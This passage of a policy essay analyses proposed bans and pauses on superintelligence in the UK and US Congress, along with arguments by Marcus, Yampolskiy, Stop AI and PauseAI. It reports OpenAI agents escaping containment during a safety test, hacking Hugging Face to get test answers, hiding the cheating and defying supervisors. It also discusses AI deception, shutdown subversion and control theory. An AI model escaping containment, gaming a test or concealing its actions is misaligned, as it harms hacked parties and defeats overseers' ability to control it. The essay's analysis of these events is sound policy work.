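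Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium or doubted that it was possible. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on regulating the next generation of models. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but saw no chance of one in the short term while Donald Trump was president. The Conservative Lord Markham pointed out that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and feared that if Britain or its allies stopped alone, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first.

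Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so Markham's fear applies more directly to a British ban with no treaty. Miotti's essay partly answers this fear. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds, and satellites can find the data centres. But Miotti admits that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Once that happened, a ban would need much more intrusive enforcement, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for not wanting a permanent one.

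The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not offer a moratorium. She said existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use and that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She refused to speculate about new laws, and argued that Britain's security also depended on being competitive in AI. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had objected to this approach before she spoke. He argued that regulators can restrict how people use a system only while somebody can control it, so rules on use would come too late for a superintelligence.

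In September the government said more directly that it would not support Sobel's bill because a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November.

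That was a Friday, when the Commons deals with bills from individual MPs. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but gives the resulting bill low priority. If time runs out before MPs reach such a bill, a single objection can block it for the day. Without government support, these bills usually have little chance of becoming law, but MPs often propose them to raise awareness (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Sobel wrote that the bill would force the government to reckon with the danger. Six days after the date for the second reading, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake planned to ask ministers to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating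 advanced AI*, 2026).

### A permanent aim or ordinary drafting

Several parts of the draft suggest that ControlAI wants the ban to be permanent. The law's first purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban, and the draft lists five provisions for the agreement, from inspections to ways of persuading other countries to join, but does not include a way to end the ban.

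The bill also sets a time limit on one of its powers. If an AI's hacking or other restricted skills became dangerous, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop using it, but only for six months at a time. Renewing the order would require a review and a statement to Parliament.

On the other hand, British criminal laws usually have no expiry date or conditions for repeal. The Theft Act has neither. Time limits are more common on powers that a minister might abuse, such as the emergency orders, than on crimes. Parliament can repeal any Act by a simple majority, so ControlAI may have seen no need for the bill to say how the ban could end. If the group mainly wants to start a debate, it also has little reason to design a licensing system for the 2040s.

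But many supporters of a ban on superintelligence expect, or at least hope, that research will change the case for it, whereas research does not make theft harmless. Parliament can provide for a later vote in the law itself. When it abolished hanging for murder in 1965, it provided that the abolition would lapse after five years unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in 1969. A bill on superintelligence could instead keep the ban in force until both Houses approved an order lifting it on stated scientific grounds.

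Clement-Jones told the Lords that ControlAI's British campaign wanted a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, and also wanted developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and obtain licences for advanced AI. The draft bill contains the ban but no licences. It has a few plain mistakes, such as a fine for ignoring precautions that refers to the wrong subsection, but a licensing system is too large to have been left out by accident. The licences may have been meant only for weaker systems, however, so their omission does not prove that ControlAI would never license a superintelligence.

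British embryo research shows how licences and an absolute limit can coexist. In the Lords, Hunt praised the Warnock committee, which recommended a fourteen-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. The law that followed allows research to be licensed up to that limit but not beyond it. Under ControlAI's draft bill, superintelligence would always be beyond the limit, so no regulator could license it. A scientist can support the fourteen-day rule without thinking it should last for ever, but anyone who wants to go further has to get the law changed.

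The bill's text therefore imposes a permanent ban, and the case for calling it a delay rests on ControlAI's other writing. *A Narrow Path* is the best evidence for a delay, because its final phase aims at powerful AI under human control. But ControlAI has never promised that this would include superintelligence, and the plan would be hard to reconcile with the bill if it did. Even if the scientists of Phase 2 worked out how to control a superintelligence, building one in Britain would still be a crime, so they would have to persuade Parliament to change the law before testing their method on one.

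## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. ControlAI had also drafted a permanent ban but did not call it one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

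### The incidents of summer 2026

In August, about three and a half weeks before the bill, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He reminded them that each company had promised to stop if its systems became too risky to control, and told them to "stand by your words". Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported his warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did nothing. In the letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published, he also pointed out that leading scientists at these companies had asked for an international "pause button".

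His main example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked, but did not know by whom. The hackers were more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They had escaped containment during a safety exercise and, Axios reported, broken into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. According to the sponsors' press release, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The newsletter Narativ reported that OpenAI needed at least a week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

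Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies. The sponsors also mention the use of AI to create new viruses, which they fear could lead to biological weapons.

OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so a law requiring proof of safety only before release would not yet have applied to them. The attack happened during the testing that should have produced that proof. It is a real case of the danger Scott Alexander described in 2023, that an AI might do harm from inside a test environment before anyone had approved it. The argument for requiring control before development is that if companies cannot contain today's agents during a test, they have little basis for promising to contain a superintelligence while they learn to control it.

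The agents' escape is a better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and a more secure site might have contained them. OpenAI also learned how they behave by building and testing them, as Dean Ball would point out. People who think engineers can fix the containment will want strict rules for laboratories, while those who think no site could contain a much more capable system will want to forbid building it, at least until there is another way to know what it would do.

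On the day of the announcement, two other members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore these guidelines.

### Two definitions, and a change between drafts

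Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with the announcement. The summary defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal.

The bill covered two kinds of AI. The first was any AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second was AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

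The word "match" in the summary would have classified human-level AI as superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people. If he was right and the summary had been law, Astra would arguably have qualified as a superintelligence.

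Before introducing the bill, the sponsors raised its threshold for superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the first definition now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That still falls well short of AI that far exceeds people at essentially everything. A system slightly better than people at six tasks in ten would qualify, even if it was useless at the other four. The threshold also depends heavily on whether "human" performance means that of an ordinary adult or of the best specialist in each field, since AI passes the ordinary adult long before the specialist.

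The second definition now covers AI that could destroy humanity as well as AI that could disempower it. It closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, and it is just as hard to test whether an AI meets it. MIRI's team resorted to a compute limit, while Sanders and Casar added a list of warning signs.

### Six traits that would make a system illegal

The bill would also ban AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Del Schlangen, who examined the introduced text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November, writes that the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and that another is bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear,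 chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. In September the sponsors also named the ability to subvert a shutdown command as a reason to ban a system.

Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits. The ban covers internal deployment, so a company could not privately use such a system to design the next one. ControlAI's British draft is much more lenient about an AI that is learning to hack, and mostly calls for developers to take precautions.

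Schlangen's main objection is that the list describes AI that companies already use. He cites the sponsors' own press release from September, in which the sponsors say that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. He writes that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

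The objection is strong, and the trait of deceiving humans makes it stronger, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. A court might read the bill as covering only deception that the AI undertakes for its own ends, but the court would have to supply that limit itself. The word "possess" extends the problem beyond AI companies, since a university that had downloaded a capable model could break the law by keeping it. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

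Casar said at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which covers only very large models, but the precursor ban applies to systems of any size. A better reply would be that the sponsors do want to outlaw some current models because they consider them dangerous. The one-page summary suggests a gentler approach, with the new department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then keep its model if it could remove the model's ability to hack. It would be much harder to remove the ability to speed up AI research, which consists largely of writing code, reasoning about experiments and reading papers.

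The permanent ban on precursors could keep much of the pause's effect in place after the pause ends. Once the department had opened, written its rules and ended the pause, a company could train a more powerful general model only if the model could not automate AI research, hack into computers or help to design a weapon. If every frontier model has at least one of these abilities, companies would still be barred from training them, even if no one had built a superintelligence.

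### What the pause covers and what would end it

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Like any fixed compute limit, this threshold would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved, though the precursor ban might still cover a model below it.

Stan reports that under the bill, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is administrative. Nobody would have to show that researchers had solved alignment, that scientists agreed or that the public approved, as other proposals require. A sensible government could probably meet the condition in a few years, which makes this the most convincing "pause" among the proposals so far, even though it has no end date.

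However, meeting this condition depends heavily on who is in power. The president nominates the head of a department, the Senate confirms the nominee, and Congress funds the department. A president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules, while a Senate that supported it could prolong it by leaving the top job empty. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test because large organisations nearly always have vacancies.

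Once the pause ended, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing the product to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. Submitting plans in advance resembles Tegmark's rule for nuclear reactors, and approval before release resembles his rule for drugs. The bill would replace the pause with safe development under licence for models that are below superintelligence and have no precursor traits.

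According to the one-page summary, the department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody builds. The summary mentions no power to license one.

### Prison, dissolution and diplomacy

People who broke or tried to evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. Under ControlAI's British bill, individuals could instead receive a life sentence, and companies would pay a fine.

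The bill would also make it US policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The American ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

Casar acknowledged at the launch that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In his recorded answer, he said that voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary commitments, but someone who worries about China could accept it and still want the law to wait for an international agreement.

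Sanders dealt with China more directly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes him comparing the task to Ronald Reagan negotiating a nuclear arms control treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he said. The comparison supports the foreign policy clause better than the rest of the bill, because the treaty they signed in 1987 bound both countries to destroy missiles, and Reagan did not scrap the American ones before negotiating. Supporters of the bill could answer that a pause is much faster to reverse than disarmament, and that a country asking others to stop is more persuasive if it has stopped itself.

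### Marcus's case for a pause without the permanent ban

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposed the bill within hours of its announcement, before the sponsors had released the full text. He did so although he is a prominent critic of AI companies and had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency.

He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until there were much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he rejected "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI". He thought it was too broad, that it would leave the United States behind, and that only an act of Congress could undo it. He recommended modeling a revised bill on wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had demonstrated enough alignment, control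 and oversight to an independent authority.

Marcus prefers a conditional ban because it gives companies a high bar and an incentive to meet it. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion on learning to control a superintelligence. If it succeeded, a conditional ban would let it build and sell one, whereas under a permanent ban it could only lobby Congress, and any competitor could benefit equally if the lobbying worked. Few investors would fund the research under a permanent ban. The company would still have some reason to study control, because it would need approval for its weaker models, but much less reason to work on methods for systems it could never sell.

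Repealing the act would require the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed the repeal. Passing the act requires the same majorities. But once it became law, political deadlock, which now prevents a ban, would keep the ban in place even if nearly every scientist believed that the danger had passed.

Ball's objection to a ban "until proven safe" also applies to Marcus's preferred wording, because the independent authority might have to let someone build a superintelligence before it could judge whether it was safe.

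Marcus also had smaller objections. He thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to compare AI with people, and that vague tests would let an authoritarian government manipulate the rules. The sponsors' change from "match" to "beat" does little to answer this, since somebody would still have to choose the tasks and the people. He also complained that the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers and neglects present ones. The summer's incidents weaken that complaint, although a break-in at one company is far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

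### The cost in medicine and money

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank, opposed the whole approach. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said these benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside the development of stronger models. He also predicted that China would keep developing AI, so the United States would lose its lead and the danger would remain.

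On medicine, Casar answered that he too is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill would not pause all AI. How far the bill would spare such breakthroughs depends on the kind of model that produces them. A specialised model that predicts protein shapes may fall below 10²⁵ operations and have none of the six traits. A general model that reads the literature, proposes a drug and plans the experiments would probably be large enough for the pause to apply. It might later fall under the precursor ban too, because knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine can also help design a poison.

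Castro treated the bill as a ban on "future advances" in general. He was responding to the announcement, in which the pause was already temporary and a regulator was to allow advanced AI again under rules. If the pause were short and the precursor ban narrow, most of the progress he described would be delayed rather than lost. His objection is therefore strongest if Schlangen is right about how broad the precursor ban is. Even if a cure were only delayed, some people would die before it arrived. Whether the delay is justified despite those deaths depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Castro does not estimate this, and neither do the sponsors in their announcement.

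### Who supported it, and for how long

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti's report for the Associated Press, which quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He said a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

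Neither Scholz nor Cerón Uribe argued that the ban should be permanent. Scholz's phrase describes a long delay, and in Cerón Uribe's first alternative superintelligence turns out extremely well, which one would hardly want to rule out forever. Both could consistently support a permanent law now and vote to repeal it in 2050. Their endorsements show that people inside the companies want to stop, but are poor evidence that these people want to stop forever.

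Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call named an AI safety organisation that endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI came closest. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He did not specifically object to the word "permanent", so his reservation could equally have been about the pause, the precursors or acting without China.

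### Would a controllable superintelligence be legal?

The always-obedient superintelligence from the imagined British laboratory would also be illegal under the American bill. Both definitions concern what a system can do, and an obedient system can still beat people at most tasks. However, the sponsors often describe their aim in ways that suggest the ban would not cover such a system.

Sanders posted on X that the country needs "a permanent BAN on superintelligence", which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that is capable of operating "independently beyond our control". Such a ban would allow an obedient superintelligence if the last phrase is part of his definition, but not if he meant it as a remark about what every superintelligence would be like. He also told the AP that nobody should want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control",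 which leaves the same question open.

In the September press release he promised to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". This wording would allow an obedient machine, though "fully" sets a high standard and "humanity" may set a higher one, since a superintelligence that answered only to one company's chief executive would be under control, but not by humanity. Casar similarly wanted Congress to ban AI "too powerful to control". He told an interviewer that the aim was to never reach "machines that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down", which would also allow a machine with a reliable off switch.

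Almost everyone who wants only a delay could support a permanent ban on *uncontrollable* superintelligence. Most countries permanently forbid the sale of new cars without working brakes, and nobody considers this a ban on cars, because manufacturers can comply by fitting brakes. Similarly, a company could comply with a permanent ban on uncontrollable AI by learning to control it. One therefore can't tell much from the word "permanent" without knowing whether loss of control is part of what the law forbids.

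S. 5493 makes no exception for a superintelligence that can be controlled. The sponsors could have added one with a few words in the definitions, but they didn't, even though they revised the first definition between the announcement and the introduction. They may not have considered the case, since both talk as if a superintelligence would be uncontrollable by nature. Still, they called the ban permanent in the announcement and then introduced a bill without this exception, so they have proposed a permanent ban. It is a clearer example than ControlAI's proposal, where the lack of an end date might be ordinary drafting. S. 5493 also contains a pause with an exit condition, so its sponsors knew how to write one.

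### Casar's narrower bill and the new Congress

The bill had little chance in the Congress that received it. Republicans controlled both houses, legislators had failed to agree on much weaker rules, and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. On the day before the introduction, he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. (He meant AI in general, so he and Sanders were not talking about quite the same thing.)

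Democrats then won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, but Sanders and Casar's bill still faces obstacles. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends, it will lapse, and they will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Trump will still be president and could veto it, and many Democrats may prefer something milder. In early December, Sanders was still asking for both the pause and the ban.

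Casar had begun to describe a smaller first step. Early in November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" covering only that, which he described as a priority for the new Congress that might even attract Republican votes. In an explanation that Reason links to, he said recursive self-improvement should not go "unabated" until "we have better control on the situation".

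That wording describes a conditional ban, or even a limit, since something that is abated may still continue. It also restricts only a method of building superintelligence. Human researchers who built one slowly, without handing the research over to AI, would not break such a law, nor would anyone who used recursive self-improvement after Congress decided that the situation was under control. A controllable superintelligence would therefore be legal, and so would even an uncontrollable one that people had designed by hand. That outcome is less likely if the main danger comes from AI that improves itself faster than anyone can check.

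"Better control on the situation" is too vague to be an exit condition. It could mean that engineers can control the systems, which might take decades, or that regulators can control the companies, which might need only the new department. Casar used the phrase in a conversation, where a precise test isn't expected, but a skinny bill would have to specify which meaning applies.

It would also have to define recursive self-improvement. Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. The bill's closest equivalent is a precursor trait, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Casar copied that, he would face the same objection, that it covers models already in use. One alternative is ControlAI's rule that a person must approve the aims and methods of an AI's experiments. An inspector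 could at least ask a company who had approved what, but it would be harder to establish whether the approval was meaningful if one researcher was signing off hundreds of an AI's proposals a day.

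## Advocates who want superintelligence never to be built

Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban without explaining what they would do about a superintelligence that people could control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody could ever control one. "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban," he told the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026. He would allow AI tools that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold, but permanently ban general superintelligence.

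Yampolskiy has been publishing the arguments behind this remark for about ten years, so it is stronger evidence of what he wants than an interview remark usually is.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects developers to face it eventually. He illustrates four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because exercise would be good for the passenger. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either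 protected or respected, but not both", since explicit control is dangerous, delegated control leaves the passenger with no control, and the other two are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

He then argues that people could not supervise such a machine, because they could not predict, understand or verify it.

His paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

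Explanations fail for a related reason. A neural network is an enormous table of numbers, and a fully accurate account of how it reached a decision may be too complex for anyone to follow. A simpler account leaves out details that may be important.

Verification means establishing beforehand that a system will behave as intended. Testers can do this for a program that books flights because they can list the likely mistakes, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the date the traveller has to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that invents new physics. A mathematical proof of safety would not need the list, but a person or machine has to check the proof, and that checker may be faulty too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes this as an infinite regress, in which every verifier needs another to check it.

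Yampolskiy compares the goal of AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. A "perpetual safety machine" would never make a catastrophic mistake, no matter how much it rewrote itself or who attacked it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, lists the premises behind this comparison: people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction, nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and a system that modifies itself could store some of its code elsewhere, where guarantees about the original would not apply.

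### What the argument proves

The proof about prediction shows only that we cannot predict everything a superintelligence will do. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but can predict that it will win and that it will stop when somebody unplugs the computer. Control depends on predictions like these. *Unpredictability of AI* concedes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, might try to avoid being unplugged. That is a serious worry, but it concerns the machine's aims, which the proof does not cover.

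He also argues that perfect explicit control of an AI is impossible, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order. A soldier given the same order would face the same contradiction, yet generals can still control armies, so the paradox does not show that an AI would be uncontrollable in practice.

The argument about verification has better mathematics behind it. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to AI. If a perfect alignment checker existed, a programmer could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker calls it aligned and behaves well otherwise. The checker would be wrong about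 that AI, so no perfect checker can exist.

But the theorem concerns *arbitrary* programs. No single method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that prints "hello" once and ends obviously does. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI from parts with proven properties instead of inspecting a finished system. In their simplest design, a second program checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. They admit that somebody would have to write this checker, which means turning human values into code. The guarantee may also fail when the model runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, because the checker evaluates each output separately and not their combined effect. The design avoids the limit set by the theorem, but it doesn't show that anyone could control a superintelligence.

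*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes an answer to the infinite regress. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, as with a sudoku, so a powerful AI could find the proof and a simple program could check it. People would need to understand only the checker, perhaps a few hundred lines long, and the specification that the AI has to meet. The specification is the weak point, because even "never send data out of this building" is hard to define, and "never harm humanity" is far harder.

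*The Alignment Trap* (2025) adds impossibility results, including a proof that safe behaviours are a vanishingly small share of all possible behaviours. That rarity alone doesn't make safety unachievable. Engineers can build sound bridges even though nearly every arrangement of steel girders would fall down, because they don't choose arrangements at random.

Yampolskiy's strongest point is that even a small risk accumulates over time. If an AI has a 1% chance of escaping control each year, the chance that it stays under control for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over enough centuries that chance falls towards zero, as it does for any fixed annual risk, however small. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as people learn, the chance of never losing control is about 98%. The dispute is therefore about whether the risk would fall or rise as the AI improved itself, which no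 theorem settles.

A permanent ban would also have to work every time, because it fails the first time somebody secretly builds a superintelligence. When asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy answered that "not doing things is very easy". That is true for one person, but it is harder for every company and government on Earth to hold back in every future decade as computing power gets cheaper.

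Yampolskiy's paper quotes people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky warned that "impossible" covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. He also said that with 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem. Christiano thought the failure to solve alignment so far was weak evidence that nobody could. More recently, Bengio told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who think control is possible. That is a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

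### When "until" means "never"

If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can't be controlled, a ban "until people can control it" would never end, so it would forbid the same things as a permanent ban. PauseAI (2024) accepts this in its published proposal, writing that alignment may be unsolvable and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems".

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because he is sure that people will never be able to control superintelligence. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification that if the companies worked out how to control their systems, it "would solve the whole problem". He could therefore truthfully say that he only wants to delay superintelligence until people can control it, though he believes that delay would never end.

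The two laws would still work differently. If controlling superintelligence is impossible, any official finding that somebody has achieved it must be a mistake, and only a conditional ban lets experts make that mistake. Someone choosing between the laws has to weigh their confidence in Yampolskiy's argument against their trust in the experts.

Around the end of 2023, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued against safety research in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He reasoned that if every safeguard has some flaw, and a superintelligence can exploit any flaw, then work on "safer" AI merely encourages companies to continue, believing that somebody will find a solution in time. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". When Hunt asked what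 would happen if AI improved explosively before anyone had even a good-enough solution, Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question."

Hunt has a point about research that mainly makes a dangerous product look respectable. But safety researchers also find reasons to stop, and Yampolskiy's own papers are safety research. Hunt's remedy is odder still, because he argues that no solution will ever come but asks for a global pause on frontier models while humanity holds a debate. If no solution will ever come, the only sensible outcome of that debate is never to build superintelligence.

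Yampolskiy thought that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt suggested one in a trillion rising to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy jokingly replied, "So you're telling me there's a chance." His 1% was still more than most physicists would give a perpetual motion machine. By 2026 he was comparing the odds of controllable AI to those of building such a machine, which he put at zero.

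### Stop AI and PauseAI

*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the founders of the protest group Stop AI met through PauseAI and left because it forbids civil disobedience. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group also differs from PauseAI in wanting superintelligence never to be built.

In its proposal, Stop AI asks governments to "permanently ban" AI that is smarter than people. It argues that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". In another text, Stop AI repeats this demand and also calls for OpenAI to be closed.

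| | Stop AI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| What governments would stop | General-purpose AI as capable as GPT-4 or more so | Training of the most powerful general AI |
| Existing models | Governments destroy the general-purpose ones | Most stay legal |
| What ends the stop | Nothing | Knowing how to build such AI safely and keep it under democratic control |
| Who judges | A US agency whose members believe control is impossible | An international agency like the one for atomic energy |
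| Tactics | Non-violent civil disobedience | Lawful protest and lobbying |

Most advocates of a conditional ban want judges whom evidence could persuade, but Stop AI would exclude from its proposed agency anyone who thinks such persuasion is possible, because it fears that they would fail to enforce the ban.

Some of Stop AI's other demands are hard to take literally. It would start by destroying every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, then lower the limit to 10¹² operations. That is one ten-billionth of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and a modern phone can do that much arithmetic in about a second. Stop AI compares the lower limit to the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, apparently confusing a total number of operations with a number per second. It accepts that a rapid phase-out might cause infrastructure to collapse, and considers that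 better than extinction. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

PauseAI moved in the other direction, from calling for "a pause" in its October 2024 proposal to calling for "a temporary pause" by February 2025 (PauseAI 2025). The later version still says that governments should never allow the training if alignment proves unsolvable, so PauseAI hopes the pause will be temporary but doesn't guarantee it. In both versions, PauseAI demands democratic control even of a safe superintelligence, which it considers too powerful for any single company or country.

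Stop AI is a counterexample to the claim that advocates want only a delay, because its published text unambiguously calls for a permanent ban. It is less clear how well that text represents even the group's own members. Morgan describes a small, troubled group that expelled a co-founder in late 2025 after he hit its new leader. It has since talked less about extinction and more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Asked about the goal, one of its organisers said that people should demand that billionaires stop building harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to". That demand would allow the technologies to be built if the public later consented.

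### Objections to an obedient superintelligence

Some reasons for never building superintelligence would remain even if engineers learned to control it. Stephen Fry gave one when he signed the 2025 statement, saying "there is simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most from AI. In the same press release, published by Hardin, Harari argued that controllable tools can deliver AI's benefits more safely.

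If tools can cure the same diseases, accepting even a small risk of extinction to build a superintelligence looks foolish. But the argument depends on that risk, since nobody needs a yacht either, and that isn't a reason to ban yachts. Fry seems to have felt this, because his next sentence returns to the fear of losing control. If control were certain, the fact that we don't need superintelligence would be a reason not to spend public money on it, but hardly a reason to imprison the people who built it.

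It is also uncertain whether tools would be enough. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper includes a list of difficulties from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who thought that building tools instead of agents, much as Yampolskiy now advises, did not look tenable or at least ran into the same dangers.

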